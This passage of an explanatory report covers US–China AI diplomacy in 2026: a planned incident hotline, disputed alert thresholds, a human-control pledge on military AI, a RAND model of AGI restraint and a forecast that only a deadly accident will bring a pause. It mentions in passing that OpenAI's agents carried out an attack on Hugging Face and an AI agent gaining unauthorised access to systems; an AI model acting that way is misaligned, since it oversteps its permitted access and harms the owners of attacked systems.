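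In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous weapons, including drones. Under Horowitz's theory, this is more significant than another software contract because it changes how the military is organised. But it was only an announcement, and a new headquarters needs trained people and equipment before it can contribute to a war.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

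After a summit in Washington on 25 September, the White House said the United States and China would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of what both now call super intelligence, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). This plan is close to what the 2023 workshop on confidence-building measures proposed, and to the back channel that Robot Insurgency players wanted ready before a crisis.

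By November the plan had become slightly more specific. Bessent said the two sides would share testing methods and be able to alert each other directly about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But as of 17 November, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

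The channel's usefulness could depend on the threshold for an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. The 2023 participants had also been unable to settle what counts as an incident.

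Triolo added that each government would first need a way to make its own companies report incidents. The July timeline shows why, since even with a hotline, Washington could not have explained the attack to Beijing on 13 July. OpenAI hadn't yet worked out that its agents were responsible. If the target had been a Chinese bank, Beijing would have had a week to interpret the attack without an explanation from Washington.

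#### A promise about human control

After returning from the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, one covering "any military decisions" and the other only "major" operations. Under the narrower version, an air defence system could fire at an aircraft, or an AI agent could break into a power company, without anyone clearly breaking the promise. Human involvement could also mean an officer who approves each recommendation without time to check it, which was the danger that worried survey respondents most. The agreement has some value as a shared statement of intent, but neither side could show that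 the other had violated it.

#### Could the two countries agree to hold back?

A more ambitious agreement would restrain the race to AGI. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* describes a mathematical model of two states that might both prefer restraint but can't directly see whether the other is cheating. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI companies. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, it can comply, race openly or cheat in secret.

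Domestic oversight is essential in the model because a government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't prove to a rival that they are complying. Fear of a catastrophe deters some cheating but won't stop a state that mainly wants to be first.

Restraint also gets harder as AGI approaches. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a state would gain 10 points by cheating and its rival could punish it by 2 points a year until AGI arrives. With ten years left, the punishment would total 20 points, so the state would lose by cheating. With three years left, the punishment would total only 6, so the state would gain by cheating even if its rival caught it immediately. For the same reason, RAND's researchers recommend penalties or rewards that would still apply after AGI. A state that expects AGI by 2030 therefore has less time to build a working agreement than one that expects it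 in 2050, and more reason to doubt that its rival will keep to one.

In October, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI published an analysis based on interviews with arms-control negotiators, which concluded that a treaty is unlikely on the present course. They discussed it with Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. Jeremie Harris gave the need for Senate ratification as one reason, and said the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown doesn't exist yet. The brothers' own forecast is that Trump and Xi will make an emergency deal only after an AI accident has killed many people. The Hugging Face attack supports this only weakly, because it killed nobody and within about ten weeks the two governments had agreed to a channel, though not to slow down.
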